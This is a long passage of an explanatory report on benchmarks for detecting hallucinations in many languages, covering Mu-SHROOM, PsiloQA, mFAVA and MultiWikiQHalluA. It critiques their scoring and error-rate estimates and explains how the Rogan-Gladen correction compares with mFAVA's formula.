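When an answer contains two errors, a detector that finds both but marks a little too much can score slightly lower than one that misses an error. Most readers would prefer the detector that finds both. An IoU of about 0.5 can therefore mean that a detector misses half the errors, or that it finds them all but marks different boundaries from the annotators.

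For this score, a character counts as wrong if more than half of the annotators marked it. If an answer has no wrong characters, a detector gets 1 for marking nothing and 0 for marking anything. The score for a language is the average over its answers.

A majority vote hides disagreement between annotators, so Vázquez and colleagues also calculated the Spearman correlation between the share of annotators who marked each character and the probability that the detector gave it. This correlation depends only on the order of the values. If all three annotators mark "1934" and one of them also marks "in", a detector scores close to 1 when it gives "1934" the highest probability, "in" a lower one and the other words the lowest.

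The two measures can give opposite results. The team ATLANTIS came first in Spanish with an IoU of 0.53, but its correlation was 0.01, the same as for a baseline that marks every character. ATLANTIS therefore likely gave all characters the same probability. HausaNLP, which entered only in English, had a correlation of 0.42 but an IoU of 0.03, the same as for marking nothing. Its detector evidently ranked the characters fairly well, but its probabilities almost never passed the cut-off of 0.5.

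Several teams tried to reproduce the annotators' disagreement by using more than one model. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had one model propose spans and three others vote on them. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes models with different roles labelling each answer in parallel. MSA came first in Arabic and Basque, and CCNU in Hindi.

### Why agreement is lowest in English

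Vázquez and colleagues measured agreement among annotators by taking every character that at least one person marked, calculating the share of annotators who marked it, and averaging these shares. The average ranges from 0.49 in English to 0.87 in Italian. Unlike kappa and AC1, this measure doesn't correct for chance, so it isn't comparable with the agreement figures for MEMERAG.

Agreement also falls as the number of annotators rises. Suppose three people mark "1934" and one of them also marks "in" and the space after it. The four characters in "1934" have a share of 1 and the other three have a share of one-third, so agreement is 5/7, or 0.71. If twelve people label the answer and only one marks the extra characters, agreement falls to 0.61, although the other eleven agree completely.

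English had up to 12 annotators per answer, Spanish had 6 and Chinese had up to 6, while most other languages had 3. Agreement between annotators was also lowest in English, Spanish and Chinese. It rose when Vázquez and colleagues recalculated it with fewer annotators, but not enough to close the gap with the other languages.

Working conditions may explain some of the rest. In most languages, three people labelled all the answers after a briefing. In English and Chinese, a large pool of people labelled about 20 answers each, without a briefing. Vázquez and colleagues also suggest that hallucinations may be different in languages with more resources, but the French result, 0.81, is evidence against this.

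Much of the disagreement concerns where an error begins and ends. One question in the guidelines is about which centuries William II of Angoulême lived in. The model's answer includes a nickname, two titles and the statement that he lived "from around 1099 to 1137". If the page gives other dates, two careful annotators might find the same error but mark it differently, one marking only the years and the other including "around".

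### The best scores in each language

The competition drew 43 teams, between 21 and 41 in each language. The table compares the best team's score with annotator agreement and with a baseline that marks every character.

| Language | Annotator agreement | IoU for marking everything | Best IoU | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.79 | UCSC |
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.75 | CCNU |
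| Catalan | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.72 | UCSC |
| Farsi | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.71 | AILS-NTUA |
| Arabic | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.67 | MSA |
| English | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.65 | iai_MSU |
| Finnish | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.65 | UCSC |
| French | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.65 | Deloitte |
| Swedish | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.64 | UCSC |
| German | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.62 | UCSC |
| Basque | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.61 | MSA |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.55 | YNU-HPCC |
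| Czech | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.54 | AILS-NTUA |
| Spanish | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.53 | ATLANTIS |

The scores can't be used to rank the languages by difficulty, because a detector with no skill scores much higher in some languages than in others. The baseline marks everything, so its IoU is the average share of an answer that most annotators marked, which was 54% in Swedish and 20% in Farsi. The best Farsi and Swedish teams' scores differ by just 0.07, but the Farsi team beat the baseline by 0.51 and the Swedish team by only 0.10. In Chinese, only six of 26 teams beat the baseline.

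The answers also came from different models in each language. One small model, ProjectIndus, wrote 128 of the 150 Hindi test answers. A detector that catches this model's typical mistakes scores high in Hindi but may do worse on Hindi answers from other models.

Small differences between teams' scores mean little. When Vázquez and colleagues resampled the Arabic test answers many times, MSA beat the runner-up, UCSC, in only 65% of the samples. Most adjacent rankings were about as uncertain.

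Retrieving evidence made a clearer difference. About half of the submissions did this, and a randomly chosen one of these had a 70% chance of outscoring a submission that did not. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the system with the best average rank. It searches the web for the question, has a model list the parts of the answer that the results do not support, and then finds them in the text. In English, adding the search results raised IoU from 0.44 to 0.56.

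Searching in the original language usually worked at least as well as translating the question into English first. In Farsi, it raised IoU from 0.50 to 0.58 with the same model. People checking answers about local subjects may find better evidence in the local language, though a single test with one search service isn't enough to establish that.

### When systems match the labels better than people do

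Huang and colleagues also made their own labels for the answers in the English validation set, a separate set for developing systems. Their annotators averaged an IoU of 0.43 against the official labels, and the best annotator reached 0.48, compared with 0.57 for their best system. They conclude that simple prompting with good evidence can detect hallucinations with "better-than-human accuracy".

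The comparison doesn't support such a strong claim. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators did not have the exact pages the official annotators used and may have followed different rules. The official English annotators also agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.45 on the same answers. A majority vote among many people smooths out individual habits, such as marking "in" along with a year, so any single person will differ from it. A fairer test would measure how well each official annotator matches the majority vote of the others.

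Still, if competent people reach an IoU of 0.48, then 0.65 in English is probably closer to the practical maximum than it looks. Beyond some point, a higher IoU mainly shows that a detector has learned where these annotators tended to begin and end their marks.

### Why the data can't give an error rate

The organisers hand-picked answers that were fluent, in the right language and relevant to the question, and that appeared to contain a hallucination or something else worth labelling. This is a sensible way to collect many errors with few annotators, but it means the share of answers with errors reflects the organisers' choices more than the models' reliability.

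*Lowest Span Confidence* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations from a single answer, counts the test answers in four languages. In English, 149 answers have at least one error marked by most annotators, and 5 have none. For the other languages, the same split can be read from the score of the baseline that marks nothing, because it scores 1 only on answers without a majority-marked error.

For nine languages, Vázquez and colleagues also checked 100 randomly chosen outputs, counting factual errors and fluency errors (bad grammar or garbled wording) separately. The table shows these counts alongside the hand-picked test answers.

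| Language | Test answers with an error | Factual errors, random sample of 100 | Fluency errors, random sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 95% | 97 | 7 |
| Basque | 99% | 46 | 68 |
| Catalan | 92% | 79 | 18 |
| Chinese | 98% | 96 | 11 |
| Czech | 87% | 82 | 24 |
| Finnish | 100% | 87 | 16 |
| French | 100% | 57 | 1 |
| Italian | 100% | 70 | 3 |
| Spanish | 91% | 66 | 1 |

In the random samples, models do worse in Arabic than in French, while the test set's error rates show the opposite. The random samples are more representative because their outputs weren't chosen for their errors. Neither set ranks the languages fairly, though, because each language had its own questions and models.

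The selection also means that Mu-SHROOM can't show how often a detector would flag words in correct answers. Only five English answers are error-free, so a detector that always marks something loses very little. In practice, many answers will be correct, and a detector that flags words in most of them soon becomes useless.

### Basque, where fluency was the larger problem

Basque is the only one of the nine languages with more fluency errors than factual errors (68 against 46). It also has the fewest factual errors in the table, so models would appear to do best in Basque on a benchmark that counted only factual errors.

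The Basque test answers came from Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B, two general-purpose models from 2024. Finnish had models built for it, and its answers had only 16 fluency errors. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that the weaker fluency in Basque, Catalan, Czech and Finnish may come from a lack of resources. Garbled wording may also have lowered the count of factual errors, since it is hard to call a sentence false when its meaning is unclear.

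The organisers accepted only fluent answers, so the Basque test set leaves out much of what these models wrote. A detector's score of 0.61 in Basque therefore applies only to the better-written answers. The detector may not do as well on ungrammatical text, where it might mistake bad grammar for a false statement or miss a false statement because of the grammar.

### PsiloQA: GPT-4o as the annotator

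Mu-SHROOM has about 150 answers per language, which is too little data to train a detector. PsiloQA, which Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues presented in *When Models Lie, We Learn* (October 2025), has 63,792 training items in the same 14 languages. It grew out of training data that some of them had made for their Mu-SHROOM entry. The method has four steps.

1. GPT-4o reads a Wikipedia passage and writes three questions of increasing difficulty, each with a correct answer.
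2. Another model answers the question without seeing the passage.
3. GPT-4o compares this answer with the passage and the correct answer, and puts tags around the words that conflict with them.
4. Filters remove items with broken tags, questions that are subjective or make no sense without the passage, and refusals to answer.

As in Mu-SHROOM, the errors in PsiloQA were made by models rather than inserted. In one German item, the passage gives the Latin name of a mushroom as *Russula font-queri*, and the model answered "Amanita rubescens-Team". In another, the model gave 1932 as the birth year of an artist born in 1915. The labels again measure something between faithfulness and factuality.

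Unlike Mu-SHROOM, PsiloQA includes about 14,000 answers without any marked error. But its coverage of languages is very uneven, with nearly 23,000 items in English and about 1,500 in German. Most marked spans are shorter than five words, so a detector trained on the data learns more about wrong names and dates than about long invented passages.

### What the labels cost

Rykov and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labelling cost $535. They estimate that labelling the question-answering part of RAGTruth, an English dataset in which two people labelled each answer for $25 an hour, cost about $3,000.

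They describe PsiloQA as more than 17 times cheaper, but these figures don't give that ratio. PsiloQA's total cost is between five and six times lower. Because it is also about twelve times larger, its cost per item is roughly 60 times lower, at less than one cent compared with about 50 cents for a human-labelled answer.

At RAGTruth's hourly rate, MEMERAG's 25 hours of work on 250 English answers would have cost $625, more than the whole of PsiloQA cost. No research group on a normal budget could pay people to label tens of thousands of answers in each of 14 languages, so the choice is often between machine labels and no training data.

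Rykov and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against human annotation for only 100 answers, all in English. Three annotators with master's degrees marked the answers, and their average IoU with one another was 0.77. GPT-4o's IoU with all the text that at least one annotator had marked was 0.71, so in English it agrees with the annotators nearly as well as they agree with each other.

There is no such check for the other 13 languages. Rykov and colleagues note that GPT-4o is better at some languages than others. GPT-4o also wrote the questions and reference answers, so its mistakes may reinforce one another. If it misreads a Basque passage, it can write a wrong reference answer and then mark a right answer as a hallucination, and the filters would not catch this.

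### From PsiloQA to Mu-SHROOM

Mu-SHROOM offers an indirect check because people labelled it in all 14 languages. Rykov and colleagues trained mmBERT, a small multilingual model with 307 million parameters, on PsiloQA and tested it on Mu-SHROOM. They trained one detector per language on only that language's items, and another on all 14 languages together. The figures are intersection-over-union (IoU) scores.

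| Mu-SHROOM test language | Trained on that language only | Trained on all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Hindi | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Farsi | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Catalan | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| German | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| French | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| English | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Finnish | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Swedish | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Basque | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Spanish | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Czech | 0.31 | 0.42 |
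| Chinese | 0.31 | 0.38 |

In several languages, the detector trained on all the data comes close to the best competing teams, and in German it scores slightly higher (0.64 against 0.62). It probably had an advantage because its input includes a supporting passage, whereas finding evidence was one of the teams' main difficulties. This is still a good result for such a small model, and GPT-4o's labels must be reasonably accurate in those languages.

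The detector does much worse in other languages. In Swedish and Chinese, it scores below the baseline that marks every character, and in Finnish it scores only slightly above it. In Basque, it is 0.13 behind the best team. Rykov and colleagues don't compare their scores with the mark-everything baseline, and without that comparison, the detector's Swedish score of 0.49 looks moderately good.

Training on all 14 languages improved results in 12 of them. The largest gain was in German, which had the fewest training items. English had the most items and did not improve. Data from other languages can evidently help when a language has little training data, although the drop of 0.10 in Finnish shows that it can also do harm.

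Rykov and colleagues also compared machine labels with human ones. mmBERT scored 0.40 on Mu-SHROOM's English answers when trained on RAGTruth's human labels, and 0.59 when trained on the English part of PsiloQA, which GPT-4o labelled. This doesn't show that GPT-4o labels better than people, because PsiloQA's English part is also more than four times as large and closely resembles Mu-SHROOM. Both use Wikipedia questions, and some of the same models answered them from memory. On FAVA-Bench, an English test set with a different design, both versions of mmBERT scored 0.14.

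### Languages in the later SHROOM rounds

The organisers have held two more rounds since Mu-SHROOM. One of them, *SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025), covers English, French, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, and adds Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam and Telugu. Its questions are about prize-winning research papers on language processing. Each answer in the dataset, which is described in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025), has one yes-or-no label for factual mistakes and another for fluency mistakes. These labels separate the two problems that overlapped in Basque, but nobody marked which words were wrong, so the four new languages still have no human-marked spans from the series.

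The best systems' macro-F1 scores on factual mistakes were between 0.76 and 0.92 in the five older languages and between 0.64 and 0.72 in the four new ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", and guessing would give at most about 0.5. Scores were lower in the new languages partly because teams had training data for the five older languages but learned about the new ones only when the test began. Only two teams entered in each of the new languages.

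Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, moved on to questions about images, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. This round added no new languages, but it addressed another weakness of Mu-SHROOM, whose answers come from models that hardly anyone uses now. For 1,600 of the test items, people wrote the answers and inserted the errors themselves, so that the data would not become outdated when the models did.

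Researchers don't always use all the languages these benchmarks cover, either. *Enoki* (September 2026), a hallucination detector, was tested on both Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA, but only on their English parts.

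## mFAVA and MultiWikiQHalluA: estimating error rates language by language

Mu-SHROOM's data can't be used to estimate how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, because its organisers picked answers that looked wrong. mFAVA and MultiWikiQHalluA tried to estimate this by running detectors over large numbers of unselected answers. mFAVA found no link between a language's resources and its error rate, while MultiWikiQHalluA found far more errors in Icelandic than in English. The detectors also make mistakes, and knowing how each project dealt with them helps in comparing the results.

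### A detector trained on translated errors

mFAVA is based on FAVA, an English dataset of about 30,000 answers with inserted and labelled errors. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, translated it by machine into 30 languages and trained one detector on all of them. The detector, a modified Llama 3 8B, reads a Wikipedia text followed by an answer and labels each token of the answer as hallucinated or not. It did better than detectors trained on one language each. In Arabic, for example, F1 against human labels rose from 54.4 to 61.6.

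Measuring the detector's reliability in each language required labelled test answers. GPT-4 wrote short answers to 300 questions in every language, then inserted six kinds of error, including wrong names, invented details, unverifiable claims and opinions. This cost about $77 per language.

People also labelled the Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish answers, without seeing where GPT-4 had put the errors. This cost about $900 per language. Many annotators who passed the screening test left the study because the work was demanding.

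Obaid ul Islam and colleagues report that their annotators agreed more with GPT-4 than with one another. But the researchers had accepted only people whose labels matched GPT-4's at least 40% of the time in a screening test. All five annotators in each language also labelled the same 50 answers, and for these the researchers kept the labels of whoever agreed most with GPT-4. The human labels are therefore a less independent check on the machine labels than they appear.

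The inserted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Annotators thought 40.5% of the errors they had marked were likely to fool a reader and 46.5% were unlikely to.

### From flagged tokens to an error rate

The estimates are based on 51,133 questions that GPT-4 wrote about randomly chosen Wikipedia articles in the 30 languages. Eleven open models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters answered the questions from memory, and the detector compared their answers with the articles' introductions. As in Mu-SHROOM, this measures something between faithfulness and factuality, and a true detail can count as an error if the introduction doesn't mention it.

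The share of tokens that a detector flags isn't the error rate, because some flags are wrong and some errors go unnoticed. mFAVA corrects for both with this formula:

rate = (precision × detections) / (recall × tokens)

Suppose a detector flags 100 of 1,000 tokens, with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.50. About 80 of the flags are right. Since the detector finds half of all errors, there should be about 160 errors, which is a rate of 16%.

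The models' average error rates were between 7% and 12%. Averages for single languages ranged from 5.8% in Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, to 16.8% in Hebrew. Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. Models wrote longer answers in languages they handled well, so those answers contained more wrong tokens in total, but the proportion of wrong tokens was no higher.

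Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that models officially supporting more languages had higher error rates (correlation 0.88, p = 0.049). Those figures imply only five data points, so one more model could change the result. Smaller models made more errors overall, though in Google's Gemma family the larger model made more.

Most of the gap between Hebrew and Sindhi comes from the correction. The paper gives the detector's precision and recall on GPT-4's test answers, so one can calculate the share of tokens it flagged. The last two rows below are new calculations from published averages, so they are approximate.

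| | Hebrew | Sindhi |
|---|---|---|
| Published error rate | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Precision | 82.8% | 82.0% |
| Recall | 33.0% | 69.4% |
| Precision ÷ recall | 2.51 | 1.18 |
| Share of tokens flagged | 6.7% | 4.9% |

The detector flagged about a third more tokens in Hebrew than in Sindhi, but the published rates differ almost threefold because the formula multiplies the Hebrew figure by 2.51. This adjustment is right if the detector really misses two-thirds of Hebrew errors, but nobody checked GPT-4's Hebrew labels. If GPT-4 marked many correct words as errors, the estimate of the detector's recall would be too low, which would make the Hebrew error rate too high.

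### What the human labels confirm

To justify using machine labels in 25 languages, the team calculated three models' error rates in the other five languages twice, once using precision and recall from GPT-4's labels and once using precision and recall from human labels. The 15 pairs of rates had a correlation of 0.83.

This is weaker support than it seems, because both calculations start from the same flagged tokens and differ only in the multiplier for each language (precision ÷ recall). If one model has twice the rate of another in Turkish with machine labels, it must also have twice the rate with human labels, so the 15 pairs test only five multipliers.

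| Language | Multiplier, machine labels | Multiplier, human labels | Effect on the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.25 | 1.39 | +11% |
| Chinese | 1.21 | 1.31 | +8% |
| German | 1.04 | 0.79 | −25% |
| Russian | 1.08 | 0.92 | −15% |
| Turkish | 1.07 | 1.19 | +11% |

Machine labels still give a rough idea of the error rate, but the changes are large enough to affect comparisons between languages. With human labels, one of the German estimates falls from 11.5% to 8.7% and one of the Turkish ones rises from 11.8% to 13.2%, so the gap between them grows from 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. All five languages are also high-resource. GPT-4 probably labels Sindhi less reliably than German, but there are no human labels to measure the difference.

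### Why the formula overstates low error rates

Better labels wouldn't fix a second problem with the formula. Recall depends only on how a detector treats errors, but precision also depends on how many errors the text contains. A detector whose flags are mostly right in a text full of errors will still flag some correct words in a nearly perfect text, where they make up most of its flags.

The paper's appendix derives the formula in two steps. Multiplying the number of flagged tokens by precision gives the number of real errors among them, and dividing by recall adds the errors that the detector missed. Both steps are correct if the precision and recall hold for the answers whose error rate is being estimated. But mFAVA takes its precision from answers into which GPT-4 had deliberately inserted six kinds of error, so errors were probably much more common there than in ordinary answers.

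Obaid ul Islam and colleagues don't test what happens when the shares of errors differ. The new calculation below tests this with an invented detector that catches 80% of wrong tokens and flags 5% of correct ones (its false-positive rate).

In a test set of 1,000 tokens with 300 errors, the detector flags 240 wrong tokens and 35 correct ones. Its precision is 240/275, or 0.873, and its recall is 240/300, or 0.80. In 1,000 tokens of ordinary text with 50 errors, it flags 40 wrong tokens and about 47.5 correct ones, or 8.75% of the text. With the precision from the test set, the formula gives an error rate of 0.873 × 8.75% / 0.80, or about 9.5%. The true rate is 5%, which the formula would give if it used the precision on the ordinary text, 0.457.

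The same detector gives these results at other error rates:

| True error rate | Share flagged | mFAVA formula | Rogan-Gladen correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 13.6% | 10% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 21.8% | 20% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 30.0% | 30% |
| 40% | 35.0% | 38.2% | 40% |

The mFAVA formula is right only when the text has the same share of errors as the test set. It overestimates lower error rates and underestimates higher ones, and even a model that made no mistakes would get a rate of 5.5%. This makes languages look more alike than they are. If two languages had true rates of 5% and 20%, the formula would give 9.5% and 21.8%, shrinking a fourfold difference to just over twofold.

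### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The last column of the table uses a correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It replaces precision with the false-positive rate:

rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The formula follows from counting where the flags come from. Some are errors that the detector caught, and the others are correct tokens that it flagged by mistake:

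flagged share = recall × rate + false-positive rate × (1 − rate)

Solving this for the rate gives the correction. In the example, it is (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), which is exactly 0.05.

The correction can greatly change a result. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a study in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant women and girls, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test detects 94.1% of infections and gives a false positive for 3.1% of uninfected people. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to almost 10%.

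False positives matter most when errors are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of the content people see breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about half of the flagged items don't break the rules, though most of these are borderline cases. Missing a tenth of the violations would lower the estimate by only a tenth.

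Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction for language-model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge whose accuracy people had measured on one set of answers before it scored another. When the share of correct answers differed between the two sets, methods that relied on how often a verdict had been right in the first set gave biased results, while Rogan-Gladen did not. Lee and colleagues did not test mFAVA's formula, but it has the same weakness because it uses precision.

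The Rogan-Gladen correction still assumes that the judge or detector has the same recall and false-positive rate on both sets of answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this assumption can fail even when only the answering model changes. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, its acceptance rate was 38 percentage points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones with Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 9 points higher with Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler used error rates measured on one model to correct the other's score, a comparison in biology confidently ranked the worse model first.

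That difference, called Youden's J, is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, so the smaller it is, the more it magnifies any mistake in the measured error rates. mFAVA's Hebrew detector has a recall of only 0.33, so its J can't be more than 0.33, and a mistake of one percentage point in the false-positive rate would shift the Hebrew estimate by two points or more. mFAVA also applies precision and recall measured on GPT-4's text to answers by eleven other models, a problem Rogan-Gladen would not solve.

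### What the correction would do to mFAVA's rates

mFAVA's rates can't be recalculated directly with the Rogan-Gladen correction because the paper doesn't report false-positive rates. These can be worked out from precision and recall, but only with the share of wrong tokens in GPT-4's test answers, which the paper also doesn't report. The next table gives rough results for three possible shares, newly calculated from the published averages.

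| Assumed share of wrong tokens in the test answers | Hebrew error rate | Sindhi error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 5% |
| 20% | 16% | 2% |
| 30% | 12% | Below zero |

A rate below zero is impossible and, as Edwards and colleagues explain, means that the assumed recall and false-positive rate don't fit the observed data. In Sindhi, the detector would have a false-positive rate of 6.5% under the last assumption, yet it flagged only 4.9% of tokens in the models' answers. Either the test answers contained fewer errors than assumed, or the detector raised false alarms less often on the models' answers than on the test answers.

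Sindhi stays well below Hebrew under all three assumptions, so the formula doesn't explain the order of these two languages. But the Sindhi rate could be 5% or close to zero, depending on a number nobody has published. Differences of this size across 30 languages could easily hide or create a moderate correlation with resources.

To settle this, people would have to label a sample of the models' own answers in each language. When errors are rare, correct tokens matter most, because they show how often the detector raises false alarms. With the invented detector and a true rate of 5%, measuring false positives on 200 correct tokens would leave an uncertainty of about four percentage points either way, and 2,000 tokens would reduce it to just over one point. A real study would need more tokens, since those from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, but still far fewer than training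 a detector requires.

### MultiWikiQHalluA: from 306 languages to four

Thoresen and Smart built MultiWikiQHalluA on *MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025), an earlier dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles in 306 languages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the questions and short answers, and each answer had to appear word for word in the article. Gemini then rephrased the questions so that a model couldn't find the answers just by matching words.

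In 30 of these languages, 156 volunteers rated how natural the questions sounded. The average in each language was above 2 out of 3, or "mostly natural". They were told to ignore whether a question could be answered, so the ratings don't show that Gemini's questions made sense or that its answers were right. The aim was 5,000 questions per language, but 101 languages had too few articles to reach it. Tigrinya has 385 questions and Cherokee has 185.

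For MultiWikiQHalluA, GPT-5-mini inserted errors into the answers. The number of languages falls sharply at each later step.

| Step | Languages |
|---|---|
| Planned for the dataset with inserted errors | 306 |
| Released | 215 |
| With a trained detector | 30, all European |
| With published error rates for models | 4 |
| With published accuracy for the chosen detector | 2 |

Thoresen and Smart attribute the first drop to a shortage of resources. The two languages in the last row are Danish and German, where the detector's F1 on unsupported tokens was 0.87 and 0.86. These scores are for detecting errors that GPT-5-mini inserted. The project has no human labels of mistakes that models made by themselves.

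Five models answered 1,000 questions per language with the article provided, so MultiWikiQHalluA measures faithfulness. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one flagged token and, in brackets, the percentage of all tokens that were flagged.

| Language | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B | Cogito-Qwen 32B | Cogito-Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 (3) | 2 (1) | 3 (2) | 1 (1) | 3 (2) |
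| German | 17 (9) | 4 (3) | 6 (5) | 6 (5) | 6 (5) |
| Danish | 52 (17) | 12 (8) | 13 (8) | 9 (7) | 8 (7) |
| Icelandic | 60 (36) | 26 (17) | 27 (20) | 18 (18) | 19 (15) |

Every model did best in English and worst in Icelandic, with German and Danish in between. Thoresen and Smart conclude that error rates are higher in languages with fewer resources.

### How much of the Icelandic rate could be false alarms

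Unlike mFAVA, MultiWikiQHalluA doesn't correct its rates for the false positives that Thoresen and Smart warn about. They write that the detectors showed "strong calibration" on correct answers but publish no false-positive rate for any language. If the Icelandic detector flagged 15% of correct tokens and the English one 1%, the best model could make no errors in either language and still get its published token-level rates.

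False alarms alone probably don't explain the results for the smallest model. The Icelandic detector flagged 15% of Cogito-Llama's tokens, so its false-positive rate can't be much higher than that. Even if all those flags were wrong, the 36% it flagged for Qwen3-0.6B would mean about a quarter of that model's tokens contained real errors. In English, the detector flagged only 3% of the same model's tokens. This assumes that the detector has the same false-positive rate for every model, which Fiedler's results show isn't always true, but only a very large difference would remove the gap.

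The other problem Thoresen and Smart raise is tokenisation. Models split words from less familiar languages into smaller pieces, so the same answer has more tokens in Icelandic than in English, and each extra token is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of correct tokens. If these mistakes are independent, a correct answer with five tokens has a 10% chance of at least one flag, and one with ten tokens has an 18% chance. The extra tokens affect the share of flagged answers more than the share of flagged tokens, because they also increase the total number of tokens.

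The training data may cause false alarms too. Every correct answer in it was copied word for word from the article, while the wrong answers differed from the article, so a detector could learn to treat any change in wording as an error. That would matter more in Icelandic, where nouns change their endings (*Reykjavík* becomes *Reykjavíkur* in the genitive) and a correct answer often needs a different form from the one in the article. Nobody has tested whether this happens, but an Icelandic speaker could check by reading a hundred flagged answers.

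### Why the two projects disagree

mFAVA and MultiWikiQHalluA differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| | mFAVA | MultiWikiQHalluA |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Long answers to open questions | Short answers found in an article |
| Does the model see the article? | No | Yes |
| Correction for detector mistakes | Precision and recall | None |
| Models | 11, about 2 to 9 billion parameters | 5, from 0.6 to 70 billion |
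| Languages with error rates | 30, not including English | English, German, Danish, Icelandic |

The task may matter most. When a model has the article, its answer depends mainly on how well it reads the language, and models read Icelandic less well than English. When it answers from memory, it also has to know the facts. In mFAVA, the facts it needs differ between languages because the questions come from each language's own Wikipedia. A small Wikipedia may mostly cover well-known subjects, which would make the Sindhi questions easier than the Hebrew ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues didn't compare the difficulty of the questions across languages.

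A model can also lower its error rate in mFAVA by giving less information, since the rate counts only what it wrote. In a sample of 60 German and Arabic answers by one model, 5% were effectively "I don't know", which adds tokens without adding errors. *FactNet* (2026), a multilingual collection of facts, avoids this by excluding refusals from its error rates.

The two projects' results also differ because only mFAVA corrects its rates. Its formula understates the differences between languages if its test answers contained more errors than the models' answers. MultiWikiQHalluA's detectors may raise more false alarms in Icelandic, which would exaggerate the differences in its uncorrected rates.

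The choice of languages limits both studies, and German is the only language they share. mFAVA left out Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil, among others, because GPT-4 wrote them too poorly to produce test data. These are the languages where one would expect the most errors, so mFAVA's lack of a correlation applies only to languages GPT-4 already handled fairly well. MultiWikiQHalluA does show a trend, but with only four languages it can't separate the effect of resources from anything else particular to Icelandic.

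### Whether errors rise as resources fall

Studies that ask the same questions in every language mostly agree with MultiWikiQHalluA. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) had six open models write biographies of 485 well-known people in 19 languages. Another model split each biography into facts and checked them against Wikipedia, so the study tests factuality. The figures are average scores based on the percentage of facts that Wikipedia supported. Only English counts as very high-resource.

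| Resources | Prompt in English, English Wikipedia | Prompt in the language, English Wikipedia | Prompt in the language, Wikipedia in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 73.7 | 71.8 | 70.3 |
| High | 70.2 | 69.3 | 58.5 |
| Medium | 64.7 | 61.3 | 47.8 |
| Low | 56.9 | 47.6 | 44.4 |

In all three columns, scores are lower for languages with fewer resources, but the choice of reference also changes them considerably. In high-resource languages other than English, switching from the English Wikipedia to the local one lowered the score by almost 11 points, even though the prompts stayed the same. Local articles may contain fewer of the facts, and Mistral 7B, which did the checking, may be worse at reading languages other than English.

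The scores in the first two columns avoid this problem because every biography was translated into English and checked against the same reference. The drop of 24 points in the middle column is therefore better evidence that the models had less knowledge, or expressed less of it, in low-resource languages, though translation mistakes may explain some of the drop. The people in the biographies were disproportionately American, which probably favours English. The biographies in low-resource languages also contained fewer facts, 34 on average compared with 82 in English, so the models were less accurate despite making fewer claims.

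In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four open models short factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Accuracy dropped sharply in the languages with fewer resources. When asked for the capital of Irion County, Texas, Llama 70B correctly answered Mertzon in English and German but named other places in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

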